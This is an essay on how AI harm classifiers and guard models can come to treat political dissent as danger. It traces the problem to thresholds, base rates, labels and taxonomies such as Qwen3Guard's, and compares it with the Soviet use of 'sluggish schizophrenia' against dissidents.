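# Keeping AI harm classifiers from treating political dissent as a danger

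## How harm classifiers work and where political views can enter them

A harm classifier is a model or a set of rules that scores a text or a person for a defined kind of danger. AI companies run classifiers on conversations with chatbots, social media platforms run them on posts, and some police forces use them to rank people and places. They are often built to detect a harmful state, meaning a condition or intention that makes serious harm likely, such as psychosis, suicidal intent or preparation for violence. They can also unintentionally flag dissent, meaning peaceful expression or conduct that opposes a government, a majority view or an institution. A furious message about a minister can share most of its words with a real threat against one, and the classifier often has little other information to separate them.

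### What goes in and what comes out

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offers outside developers a free moderation model. According to its guide, a developer sends in text or an image, and the model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories (harassment, hate, violence, self-harm and so on), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. Each score is the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content, not the probability that anyone will get hurt. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film correctly scores above 0.8 for violence, because the category covers anything that depicts death, violence or injury. Only one of the 13 categories, self-harm intent, depends on what the speaker intends to do.

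A harm classifier is built from a taxonomy, a written list of categories and their definitions. People label examples according to the taxonomy, and the model learns from the labels. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a repeating loop that uses anonymized real-world data, expert labels, and synthetic examples written to fill gaps. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content but only 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.711 for threatening hate. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so the gap may overstate the difference in performance. Still, the threat categories, which matter most in political cases, are among the model's weakest.

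Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system acts. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a classifier for reviewing chatbot conversations, chose for each model it compared the lowest threshold that kept the false positive rate, the share of safe items flagged, at or below 5%. A team that can tolerate fewer false alarms can set the threshold higher, but the system will then miss more real violations. How many more depends on the model. Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so raising their threshold far enough to meet the 5% limit can mean missing many real violations.

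A low false positive rate can still leave most flags wrong if the base rate, the share of all cases examined that are harmful, is low. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and found 2.7% of them unsafe under the platform's rules. They then gave four current AI models the same rules. The models' precision, the share of flagged posts that were truly unsafe, ranged from 0.31 to 0.55. The published figures imply that the model with the lowest precision wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the safe posts, yet about two-thirds of its flags were mistakes because there were so many more safe posts than unsafe ones. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were unsafe, the same models had a precision of 0.87 or 0.88.

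Bluesky's own system made the opposite trade-off. Every flag it raised on the random posts was correct, but it caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. Anyone who runs a harm classifier has to balance false alarms against missed harms, and the most serious harms are also very rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The company compares detecting such cases to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

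### From a flag to a police report

Because so many flags are wrong, what happens after a flag matters as much as the classifier. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of possible violence in ChatGPT conversations.

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, a way of recognising copies of known files.
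2. Trained staff read each flagged conversation or account in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. OpenAI gives the reason itself: automated systems may pick up a signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it up.
3. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
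4. The company bans users who break the rules on violence. Where it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, it also makes a referral, which means that it passes the user's identity or messages to police or another outside body.

According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, reports from other users can also start the process, and milder outcomes such as a warning are possible. Users can appeal, and a successful appeal reverses the company's action, but it can't undo a referral already made to the police.

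There is a strong case for such a system, because some people do tell a chatbot what they are planning, and a company that can see this and does nothing would be hard to defend. For suicide risk the response can be fairly gentle: ChatGPT shows crisis hotlines and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. For violence, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI cites in support of its system. A Brazilian farmer had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry, and police arrested him. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that investigators received only his side of the chats. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it has not said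 how many of the 200 referrals led to an arrest or charge, or how many conversations it drew them from. The benefit is real, but its size is unknown, as is the number of harmless people among those referred.

### One angry message

In a hypothetical case, a user writes to a chatbot on the night a parliament cuts pensions: "They've robbed us again. Somebody should burn that place down with the lot of them inside." A classifier scores the message at 0.64 for violence. The system takes no action if its threshold is 0.7, but sends the message to a reviewer if the threshold is 0.6.

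The same message, with the same score, can lead to different outcomes when a reviewer reads the rest of the conversation. If the user has spent an hour on a letter to the local member of parliament and wants a slogan for Saturday's march, the reviewer dismisses the case. If the user has instead asked when the night guards change shift and how much petrol fits in a rucksack, the reviewer escalates the case, investigators judge the risk credible and imminent, and the company calls the police.

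The case is harder if the user has written nothing else, because the reviewer then has only two sentences to go on. Under OpenAI's criteria, the company can see a risk even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a means or a time. This flexibility makes sense because real attackers don't always spell out their plans, but it leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgement of how people talk when they are angry about politics.

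Courts have struggled with the same problem, even though they have far more information than a classifier does. At a rally in Washington in 1966, an 18-year-old said that if the army ever gave him a gun, "the first man I want to get in my sights" would be President Lyndon Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president, and an appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one. In Watts v. United States (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The justices called the remark political hyperbole because he spoke in a political debate, he made the statement conditional on an induction he vowed would never happen, and his listeners laughed. Of these, only the condition would appear in a transcript of his words. Justice Douglas, who agreed with the result, recalled earlier convictions that courts had let stand, including one over posters urging passers-by to hang President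 Roosevelt.

People who build training data must decide when violent political language counts as violence. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) gives "Hang the traitors" as an example of a post that its labellers would mark as political violence, though it concedes that some posts only look violent when read without their context. That label may be right for most people who write those words, but it would be wrong for many people at a demonstration.

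Psychosis poses a different problem because some of its main signs are beliefs. *Delusions and Responsibility for Action* recounts that Anders Breivik, who carried out a bombing and a mass shooting in Norway in 2011, told the psychiatrists who first assessed him that he led a Knights Templar organisation and would soon be regent of Norway. They concluded that he had delusions stemming from schizophrenia. A second team found him legally responsible, and the court decided that he held extremist beliefs shared by other right-wing groups in Norway. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* explains that the forensic psychiatrists Rahman, Resnick and Harry later coined the term in its title for such beliefs, which are rigidly held and shared with others but not delusional. The boundary between these beliefs and delusions is still disputed. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* notes that the main American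 diagnostic manual defines an overvalued idea as one that a person's culture or subculture does not accept, rather than one shared with others.

Breivik was extremely dangerous, but the court found that he was not psychotic. A psychosis classifier that flagged his politics would have been wrong about him and about everyone who held similar views but never hurt anybody. A violence classifier should have flagged his preparations, because the danger lay in what he was getting ready to do. His opinions were at most a reason to look for those preparations.

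### Where the politics gets in

The pensioner's message can go wrong at five points, and a fault at any one of them is enough.

Political views can enter first through the written definition of harm. If the taxonomy lists "hostility to state institutions" as a harm, the letter to the member of parliament counts as harmful, and a more accurate classifier will flag it more reliably. The wording of the definition also matters. When Majumdar and colleagues gave their models detailed rules and exceptions instead of bare category descriptions, the share of posts flagged fell by roughly half, with no change to the models.

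Political views can also enter through the training labels. Labelling takes judgement, and even experts differ. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate chatbot replies in mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. If labellers read "burn it down" as a figure of speech from one party's supporters and as a threat from another's, the model can learn to use the second party's name as a proxy, a feature that stands in for the harm itself.

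The threshold is the third place where political views can enter. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 is politically neutral on paper, but it flags more borderline cases, and heated political talk probably makes up a good part of those.

Past enforcement also feeds back into classifiers, because companies train them on what their systems have already collected and reviewed. If last year's reviewers looked mostly at one movement, this year's data will hold more flagged examples from that movement, and the next model may direct reviewers to it again.

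The last way political views can enter is through later use of the classifier's flags for another purpose, which may not require any change to the classifier. An official who wants to know who is going to a march can be interested in a flag that a company stored to prevent violence. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 146 requests for the content of user data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 in emergencies. These totals aren't evidence of abuse, but they show that governments routinely ask for stored conversations.

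A wrong flag seldom reveals which of the five caused it. *TWGuard* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model (a separate model that labels a chatbot's prompts or replies as safe or unsafe), on prompts from Taiwan. Of the 21 harmless prompts it flagged, 18 involved politics. One asked the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine. *TWGuard* suggests that the model is sensitive to political topics more broadly. That sensitivity could come from the model's definitions, labels or threshold, and finding the cause would require examining these parts separately.

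### Error, widening and misuse

Anyone who takes it apart also needs to know how the fault arose, because the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the pensioner's message reaches the police.

A classifier may flag an angry man as a potential arsonist through an honest mistake, even when the definition of harm is sound and everyone involved wants to catch arsonists. In that case, better labels, a reviewer with more context and a working appeal all help, as does nearly anything that makes the classifier more accurate.

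Or the system may have gradually come to flag a wider range of text. The company might lower the threshold slightly after an attack and add a category a year later, with a sensible reason for each change. The range can also widen without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI warns developers that it keeps upgrading its moderation model, so rules built on the old scores may need recalibrating. If the system now flags more dissent without finding more harm, it has undergone political drift. Correcting individual mistakes won't reveal this drift, because the flag on the pensioner may be correct under the new rules. Detecting it requires a fixed point of comparison, such as a set of lawful political texts that the classifier should never flag, and a dated record of who changed what.

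People in power can also misuse a harm classifier deliberately, for example to list everyone who attended a march. The language of safety or medicine can give them cover, as it did when Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents as mentally ill. A more accurate classifier makes this misuse worse because it finds dissidents faster. Tests run by the same institution don't help much, because it can rewrite them. Limits that the institution cannot lift by itself can help, such as a law, a court, an outside reviewer with access to the records, or a decision never to keep the data.

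## How psychiatric diagnosis was extended to dissidents

The diagnosis that Soviet psychiatrists used against dissidents from the 1960s to the 1980s began as an attempt to catch schizophrenia early. Doctors in several countries had noticed that patients often seemed moody, tired or withdrawn well before they showed the best-known signs of the illness, which are hallucinations, delusions and disordered thinking. They hoped treatment would work better if it started then. But many people have these early traits, and most of them never become psychotic.

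### The search for early schizophrenia

Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who coined the word schizophrenia, described a "latent" form of it that he thought was common and mostly overlooked. In a later edition of his textbook, quoted in *“Early Psychosis” as a mirror of biologist controversies* (Rzesnitzek, 2013), he admitted that nobody could yet define where an odd personality ended and the illness began. The historian Schacht argues in *Was uns Schizophrenie heisst …* (2023) that latent schizophrenia was mainly a retrospective concept, which doctors could use to work out when a psychotic patient's illness had started. Using the same vague signs to predict schizophrenia in someone who has never been psychotic is a much weaker inference.

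Soviet research on mild schizophrenia began in 1924 at a Moscow institute for preventing mental illness. Its director, Lev Rozenshtein, openly attributed the concept's growth to changes in psychiatric practice. The state had closed private practices and set up outpatient clinics, called dispensaries, where psychiatrists did preventive work among people whom doctors had usually considered healthy or merely "nervous". The base rate of schizophrenia must have been far lower in these clinics than on a hospital ward.

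The definition of schizophrenia nevertheless kept widening. According to Sher and Gibson (2021), in *Pioneering, prodigious and perspicacious*, a study of the child psychiatrist Grunya Sukhareva, people with schizophrenia made up a third of all patients in Soviet psychiatric hospitals by 1928. In the early 1930s Rozenshtein declared "mild schizophrenia" a separate disease, which included fairly minor anxiety, melancholy and lethargy. Other leading psychiatrists often considered mood swings or a fixation enough for a diagnosis if schizophrenia ran in the family. Sukhareva tried to bring some order to these diagnoses by observing 107 children and sorting their illnesses by speed. She called the slow, steady form "sluggish" and the form that came in sudden attacks "rapid".

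V. P. Osipov, a psychiatrist who ran the Military Medical Academy in Leningrad, complained in the 1930s that doctors were handing out the diagnosis thoughtlessly and that unscrupulous officials were using it to get rid of subordinates they had quarrelled with. He attacked the concept at a national congress in 1936, and it fell out of favour. Politics helped him, because widespread borderline illness was embarrassing for a state that claimed socialism would do away with ill health (Heath-Kelly, 2022, *Cold War Psychiatry, Extremism, and Expertise*).

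### A disease that need not show

Andrei Snezhnevsky, the dominant Soviet psychiatrist from the mid-1960s, made mild schizophrenia central to the profession again. Schacht traces Snezhnevsky's version to Bleuler's latent form, a mild form described by the psychiatrist Arthur Kronfeld, and Sukhareva's word "sluggish". Sukhareva had used the word to describe the pace of an illness, but Snezhnevsky made it a type of schizophrenia, alongside types such as catatonic schizophrenia. *Sluggish schizophrenia in the modern classification of mental illness* (1989), which presents the Soviet view, defines it as an independent category rather than an early stage, with a slow course and subclinical signs (too faint to amount to an obvious illness).

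This change meant that hardly anything a person did afterwards could count against the diagnosis. If mild symptoms are an early stage of schizophrenia, the doctor is predicting that the patient will get worse, and a patient who is still well twenty years later is evidence that the doctor was wrong. But if the mild form is a disease in itself, that patient simply has the mild form.

*Politicization of psychiatry and the improvement of ethical standards in the 1970s* describes how Western psychiatrists narrowed the diagnosis of schizophrenia to its most severe forms during the 1960s and 1970s, while Snezhnevsky's school kept its broad definition.

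Few Soviet doctors were in a position to object. Snezhnevsky controlled the main psychiatric journal for two decades. His follower Georgy Morozov headed the Serbsky Institute in Moscow, which supervised forensic psychiatry (the assessment of suspects for the courts) nationwide. Psychiatric News' *‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive* reports Ukrainian psychiatrist and dissident Semyon Gluzman's explanation that doctors outside Moscow were too poorly trained to have much chance of challenging a diagnosis made there.

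### How complaining became a symptom

In 1970 two psychiatrists, Nikolai Zharikov and Yuri Liberman, issued guidance for Soviet doctors that listed 76 "syndromes" of schizophrenia. Schacht finds that they clearly tied only five of these to particular forms of the disease. Number 56 was "metaphysical intoxication", which an examiner could find in anyone whose interest in philosophy or modernist art seemed excessive. The guidance also described "paranoial" behaviour, which a person showed by writing endless complaints in pursuit of a "just" cause (the quotation marks are in the original), carefully filing his letters and keeping a detailed diary.

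The diagnosis resembles a real condition. Psychiatrists in many countries have met people who wreck their lives over a grievance that no court ruling or apology could settle. But Soviet dissidents relied on peaceful methods such as letters of complaint, and someone who writes to a prosecutor about an illegal search has good reason to keep copies. The diagnostic description does not depend on whether the complaint was true.

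Other symptoms were more openly political. Heath-Kelly cites the psychiatrists Merskey and Shafran, whose 1986 review of Russian journal articles found that Snezhnevsky's system attributed "reformism" to these patients, along with introspection, obsessive doubts and conflicts with parents and other authorities. They thought doctors elsewhere would probably have diagnosed many of the patients with depression, anxiety or a personality disorder. As late as March 1989, Anatoly Smulevich, one of the main researchers on sluggish schizophrenia, told visiting Americans that its symptoms included anti-Soviet thinking and "delusions of reformism". When they discussed a man who had written books about freedom, Smulevich objected that the man had neglected everything else in his life.

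The Americans found the same reasoning in other diagnoses. According to Psychiatric News, their report mentions "unitary activity", which meant strong commitment to a single cause such as political reform. It also mentions a patient with an "inability to live in society without being subjected to arrest for his behavior", a symptom the police could produce by arresting him.

### Leonid Plyushch

Leonid Plyushch was a Ukrainian mathematician who wrote for the underground press and belonged to a human rights group. The KGB, the Soviet security service, arrested him at home in Kyiv in January 1972 and took him to Lefortovo prison in Moscow. Psychiatrists from the Serbsky Institute examined him there.

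In September a second commission, led by Snezhnevsky himself, came to the prison. Schacht reproduces the conversation from Plyushch's memoir, so only one side's account of it survives. Plyushch said that the investigators wanted him to be schizophrenic. He asked for a proper examination in hospital, with objective tests and a psychiatrist whom he or his wife trusted. Snezhnevsky replied that brain recordings, psychological tests and biochemistry proved nothing. He asked why Plyushch distrusted doctors he didn't know. Plyushch answered that he did know them, from samizdat, the banned writing that dissidents copied and passed around by hand.

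The second examination was hardly a check on the first, because the man reviewing the diagnosis had shaped it. He also ruled out in advance every kind of evidence Plyushch could have offered against it.

The psychiatrists diagnosed sluggish schizophrenia with reformist delusions. A court in Kyiv heard the case in January 1973 without Plyushch present and committed him to a special psychiatric hospital in Dnipropetrovsk, a closed institution under the interior ministry. Staff there gave him heavy doses of haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, and his wife found him swollen and barely able to talk. *Psychiatry as a Tool of Repression Against Dissidents in the USSR* (2011) records that the health minister had already told the Communist Party's Central Committee in 1971 that living conditions in the special hospitals were not good enough for treating the mentally ill. After a long campaign by his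 wife and by mathematicians abroad, the authorities let Plyushch emigrate in January 1976.

For the authorities, sending a dissident to a hospital had advantages over sending him to a camp. A commitment had no fixed end, and the patient usually had to renounce his views to get out. It also discredited those views by labeling them symptoms.

### Two outside checks

The International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia is one of the best tests of Soviet diagnosis, although it wasn't designed to look for abuse. The World Health Organization ran it from April 1968 to September 1969 and examined 1,202 patients at centres in nine countries, including ones in Moscow and Washington. *WHO International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia* (Sartorius, Shapiro and colleagues, 1972) describes the design. Patients were 15 to 44 years old, had no sign of organic brain disease and showed at least one symptom from a fixed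 list. Psychiatrists at every centre used the same structured interview, and an assessment could last five hours. To check consistency, two psychiatrists rated every sixth patient at the same time, and raters from several centres scored 21 interviews. Agreement was satisfactory, though slightly lower between centres than within them.

So the psychiatrists could largely agree on what they saw in patients but differed in how they diagnosed it. *The International Pilot Study of Schizophrenia* (Leff, Sartorius and colleagues, 1992) reports that the patients diagnosed with schizophrenia were very similar at seven centres, while doctors in Moscow and Washington applied the diagnosis to a wider range of people. A computer program called CATEGO, which sorted all the patients by one set of rules, confirmed the difference. The Moscow team also used its own terms for the types of schizophrenia, and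 the organisers had to classify its "sluggish" cases as "latent" because they had no better category.

The study probably understates how broadly Moscow psychiatrists could apply their concept, because it included only people who had come to a psychiatric service and had a definite symptom. A healthy dissident would not have qualified. The study also shows that the breadth of the concept alone doesn't explain what happened to Plyushch, since the Americans' concept was broad too and the United States had no comparable system for committing dissidents.

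The second check, a direct search for abuse, came in February 1989, when the Soviet government let in a delegation of 26 American psychiatrists, forensic experts and specialists on the Soviet Union. They interviewed 27 current or former patients on video, according to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Gets APA, WPA Scrutiny Over Abuse of Psychiatry* (2016). *Soviet Psychiatry and Human Rights* explains that this visit was more credible than earlier ones because the Americans picked the patients themselves and named the four hospitals they would inspect only a week before they arrived.

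William Carpenter, a schizophrenia researcher who had also worked on the WHO study, was in a team of four that interviewed people recently released from hospital. The team judged that none had schizophrenia or any other psychotic illness, though some had lesser symptoms. Carpenter remembered one robust, assertive man in his fifties who might have been a little grandiose, or might have made a charismatic politician in another country. The delegation called the general problem "hyperdiagnosis", meaning that doctors had stretched diagnostic categories to cover a range of normal behaviour.

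The sample can't show what share of all Soviet patients were misdiagnosed, because the Americans chose people they already suspected of being political cases. The results could also be skewed because the interviewers knew why each person was there, and some former patients may have been ill earlier and recovered. That last possibility only partly defends the Soviet diagnoses, since the doctors' own theory treated schizophrenia as a lifelong disease.

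### Was the category built for repression?

Psychiatric News describes sluggish schizophrenia as a "convenient diagnosis" that Snezhnevsky "managed to invent". Schacht disagrees. She thinks it unlikely that he designed the diagnosis to lock up healthy people, and argues that in a country with independent courts and doctors who didn't depend on the state for their jobs, it would have been one of many debatable classifications. Heath-Kelly goes further and suggests that some psychiatrists may have made these diagnoses sincerely. She criticises British psychiatrists for never examining how the Soviet concept had developed. But she also repeats a claim that Snezhnevsky revived the concept in response to Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's remark that only a madman could oppose socialism.

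The dates and the patient numbers both support Schacht. Mild schizophrenia was a research topic forty years before the dissident trials. Smulevich told the Americans that 38.1% of all Soviet schizophrenia patients had the sluggish form. Estimates of the number of dissidents in psychiatric hospitals run to thousands, so the great majority of people with this label must have been ordinary patients. Many of them may also have been misdiagnosed, with nobody abroad campaigning for them.

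Even if psychiatrists developed the diagnosis in good faith, the state later abused it. Schacht describes how local police and KGB officers suggested the diagnosis they wanted, and how doctors who refused risked dismissal or prosecution. KGB files that later became public confirm that the state deliberately used psychiatry against the human rights movement.

Senior psychiatrists also protected the diagnosis when it came under attack. In the ninth edition of its International Classification of Diseases, the WHO included latent schizophrenia but warned that no generally acceptable description of it existed and did not recommend the category for general use. Schacht compared this text with the version the Soviet health ministry printed for its doctors in 1983. The ministry left out the warnings, added sluggish schizophrenia to the heading, and gave it several subtypes, including a "paranoial"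 one. In the preface, it told readers that the schizophrenia section had not changed in any important way. Of the 37 people credited, 20 came from the Serbsky Institute or an affiliated institute and eight from Snezhnevsky's own institute.

A provincial doctor who doubted the diagnosis and looked it up in 1984 would therefore have found that it seemed to have international endorsement. Schacht argues that it then hardly mattered whether the doctor was malicious or merely overworked, because either would have reached the same answer by following the book. By then, honest error, gradual widening and deliberate misuse, the three causes described in the previous section, were all at work.

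Carpenter thinks a stricter system would not have prevented this. He told Psychiatric News that Soviet psychiatrists could have used any manual to label dissidents, including the American one, whose definition of mental disorder excludes political deviance on its own. He is right that no definition can stop a doctor who is prepared to lie, but a stricter one would have made lying necessary. To diagnose schizophrenia under a narrow rule, a doctor would have had to report voices or delusions that the patient didn't have, and another examiner could have discovered the lie. Under Snezhnevsky's rule, an honest description of a stubborn man who wrote letters was enough, so even a conscientious doctor could take part. A strict rule also does little good unless someone independent can check the facts, and Plyushch asked for such a check and didn't get one. Even a perfect medical safeguard might only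 have led the state to send more dissidents to labour camps instead.

### What brought change

In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled documents on the psychiatric confinement of six people to the West. Gluzman, then in his twenties, assessed a prominent inmate, General Petro Grigorenko, from the available records and concluded that he was sane. Both men spent years in prison and labour camps as a result, and while there they wrote a manual for dissidents on how to prepare for a psychiatric examination.

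The World Psychiatric Association (WPA), which brings together national societies, did nothing at first because it held that its constitution gave it no power to pursue complaints against a member. The British and American societies kept pressing, and in 1977 the WPA's congress in Honolulu adopted a code of ethics, the Declaration of Hawaii, and condemned the Soviet Union by name for the political abuse of psychiatry. The British committee on ethics thought the code "innocuous", partly because Soviet psychiatric commitments were legal under Soviet law. Heath-Kelly found in the committee's archive that the Royal College of Psychiatrists had itself campaigned against political abuse for years without defining the term, and settled on a definition only in 1984, after an outside body asked for one.

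Early in 1983, with a vote on expulsion likely at that summer's congress, the Soviet society resigned from the World Psychiatric Association. Some campaigners soon doubted that they had won anything. The American psychiatrist Walter Reich had opposed expulsion because meetings were a place to confront Soviet colleagues, and now those colleagues had no reason to attend. A member of the British committee also admitted frustration, because the practice could continue with even less scrutiny.

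The main change over the next few years was in the Soviet government. Under Mikhail Gorbachev the press began to write about psychiatric abuse, the authorities released patients, and the foreign ministry agreed to the American visit. Soviet psychiatrists also wanted to rejoin the WPA, which gave outsiders leverage. In October 1989 the WPA readmitted the Soviet society on conditions. Soviet delegates had to acknowledge that political abuse had taken place, and the WPA sent a team to inspect hospitals in 1991. Human Rights Watch also wanted those responsible to be investigated and punished, independent psychiatric associations to have legal status, and the Soviet press to publish the whole American report.

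The caution was reasonable. Loren Roth, the delegation's leader, testified after the visit that the confinement of dissidents had "not yet come to an end", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Psychiatric Abuses Continue, Americans Say*. The same hierarchy was still in charge. *Current situation in Soviet psychiatry regarding political abuses* (1989) warned that a more repressive leader could easily start "processing" large numbers of people again because the system for doing so was still in place.

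### Other countries and other politics

Russia has revived some of the Soviet practice. *Back in the USSR* (Nasedkin, 2021), an activist's blog post, describes the case of Dmitry Nadein, a former volunteer for the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in the Siberian city of Irkutsk. Investigators charged him with condoning terrorism after he shared a news item about another person's conviction for the same offence. Examiners diagnosed him with "sluggish schizophrenia" and called him especially dangerous, and in July 2021 a military court ordered compulsory treatment. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian courts have also committed people for anti-war statements, including Viktoria Petrova of St Petersburg in 2023. These cases show that courts will still accept this kind of diagnosis, though they are too few to establish that the Soviet system has returned.

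Among the other communist states of Eastern Europe, *Ending political abuse of psychiatry* finds extensive reports of systematic abuse only in Romania, and isolated cases in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria.

In China the police run their own secure psychiatric hospitals, called Ankang ("peace and health"). Robin Munro, a British human rights researcher, argued in 2002 that these and other hospitals had held large numbers of political prisoners, drawing much of his evidence from Chinese psychiatric publications. The psychiatrists Sing Lee and Arthur Kleinman accepted that abuses occurred but thought his evidence too weak to show a nationwide policy. They thought some cases could be misdiagnoses by badly trained doctors. Nobody outside the Chinese state knows how many people have been affected, but many are petitioners, who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, as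 Chinese law allows. A mental health law that took effect in 2013 was meant to restrict forced admission, but a BBC investigation in 2025 identified dozens of people whom the authorities had sent to hospital after they protested or complained, including a student who was 17 when he demonstrated.

Democracies have their own examples. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, proposed a disease called drapetomania, which supposedly made enslaved people run away. Few doctors seem to have used the diagnosis, and writers in the North mocked it. The category was political from the start, without having to be widened, because it was defined entirely by an act of resistance.

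In *The Protest Psychosis* (2010), the psychiatrist Jonathan Metzl describes a subtler case from the records of Ionia State Hospital in Michigan. Before the 1960s, many of its schizophrenia patients were white women whom staff regarded as harmless. During the civil rights era, the diagnosis shifted towards Black men from Detroit, whom staff described as hostile and dangerous. The American diagnostic manual of 1968 had added hostility and aggression to its description of paranoid schizophrenia, and some psychiatrists of the time wrote of a "protest psychosis" among Black activists. Metzl studied only one hospital, and a change in whom the courts sent there could explain part of the shift. Even so, staff at Ionia recorded anger about racism as a symptom without orders from a security service.

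### When the extremist has killed someone

By contrast, nobody doubted that Anders Breivik was dangerous, because he had killed 77 people, but two psychiatric teams disagreed about whether his beliefs were symptoms of mental illness.

The first team, Synne Sørheim and Torgeir Husby, interviewed a man who said he had the authority to decide who should live and die and who used strange compound words for his enemies and his own rank. They interpreted his claims as grandiose delusions and the words as neologisms, invented terms that can be a sign of psychosis. A national board of forensic experts raised no major objection to their report. After a public outcry, the court appointed Terje Tørrissen and Agnar Aspaas, who compared his statements with the far-right writing he had absorbed. Much of what he said then looked like an extreme version of an existing ideology, and they diagnosed a personality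 disorder instead.

The disagreement mattered because Norwegian law at the time exempted anyone who was psychotic during a crime from punishment. The prosecution asked for psychiatric care, but Breivik insisted he was sane, since a diagnosis would have discredited his cause, much as one had discredited Plyushch's. The court found him sane and in August 2012 sentenced him to 21 years of preventive detention, which judges can extend.

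An examiner who ignores politics can mistake political jargon for madness, as the first team to examine Breivik apparently did. But knowing the politics can also mislead an examiner, because a psychotic person may build delusions out of whatever ideology is around, and a doctor who recognises the slogans may stop looking for illness. Asking whether other people share the belief helps somewhat. It would have protected most Soviet dissidents, who had a movement behind them, but not a lone critic in a provincial town. A mistake about Breivik's sanity also mattered less than one about a peaceful dissident's would, because he had killed people and would have been locked up under either report, while the diagnosis is the only ground for confining a dissident who has hurt nobody.

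### What carries over to a classifier

The main fault of sluggish schizophrenia as a diagnosis was that nothing counted against it, and a harm classifier can have the same fault. A reviewer can test for this by asking what would lower a user's score. If the classifier treats a denial as concealment and years of harmless messages as a slow build-up, it can't clear anyone.

The Soviet list of symptoms is also a useful reference. It includes repeated complaints, careful records and devotion to one cause, which are all common in people pursuing a grievance lawfully. A model that scans for fixation before an attack may detect all three. Some attackers really are fixated in this way, so the signal is still useful, but it needs to be combined with other evidence, such as a weapon, a target or a plan.

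A close parallel to Rozenshtein's dispensaries is a model that performs well on messages to a crisis line and is then applied to every user of a chatbot. The 1983 classification shows why it is also useful to compare the definitions a company publishes with the version its reviewers use, and to check whether any warnings have been dropped. If the team that wrote the definitions also hears the appeals, users are in the same position as Plyushch was before the second commission, which is one reason for independent review.

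Other parts of this history don't apply to classifiers. A classifier has no career to threaten, so a security service would have to pressure the people who set its rules. It also can't refuse, as Gluzman did. It can't confine or drug anyone, and it does harm only when a person or an institution acts on its output. If the owner gives them access, outsiders can also test it in a way that was impossible with Snezhnevsky, by submitting the same message a thousand times with only the politics changed to see whether the score changes.

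Soviet patients had one advantage over people flagged by a classifier, who may never find out that they were scored. The patients knew they had been diagnosed, and psychiatrists had to put their reasons in written reports, some of which Bukovsky smuggled out.

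## Written definitions that count political views as harm

Soviet psychiatrists' definition of schizophrenia let them treat a stubborn political opinion as a symptom. The written definitions behind AI filters and counter-terrorism programmes can cause the same problem, though few of the people who write them set out to ban opinions. They usually start with an act, such as a bombing, and extend the definition to people who encourage it, then to people who create a climate for it, and sometimes to people who merely share the bombers' beliefs. Each step has a reason, since a system that acts only after a bombing can't prevent it, but each step also takes in many more people who will never hurt anybody.

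### Political categories in guard models

Qwen3Guard, the guard model that flagged harmless political prompts from Taiwan, has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", whose definition is much narrower than its name. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, limits the category to deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The information must be "demonstrably untrue" and pose a risk of public deception or social harm. A request for a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine doesn't meet that definition, and neither does calling a minister a disgrace.

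The definition is hard to apply, though, because a model can't tell from one sentence whether the writer knows it is false, and can check the claim only against its training data. On a disputed question, such as how many people died in a crackdown, the model may favor the account that appears most often in that data. Another category, "Unethical Acts", includes extremism, injustice and offensive language, but the Qwen Team doesn't define these terms.

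The team admits that people disagree about harm. It added a "controversial" level between "safe" and "unsafe", which a developer can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On one public set of test prompts, the largest model scored 91.4 out of 100 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Which mode is more accurate depends on where the people who built each test drew the line between safe and unsafe.

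The narrow wording can also disappear when someone else builds on the model. *VirbiusGuard*, by the developer i1see1you, describes a small classifier derived from Qwen3Guard and trained to treat any mention of a political or religious topic as a violation. The developer warns that the classifier will block neutral mentions too, and that allowing them requires relabeling the data and retraining. One of the flagged examples is a question about how the US government could have carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

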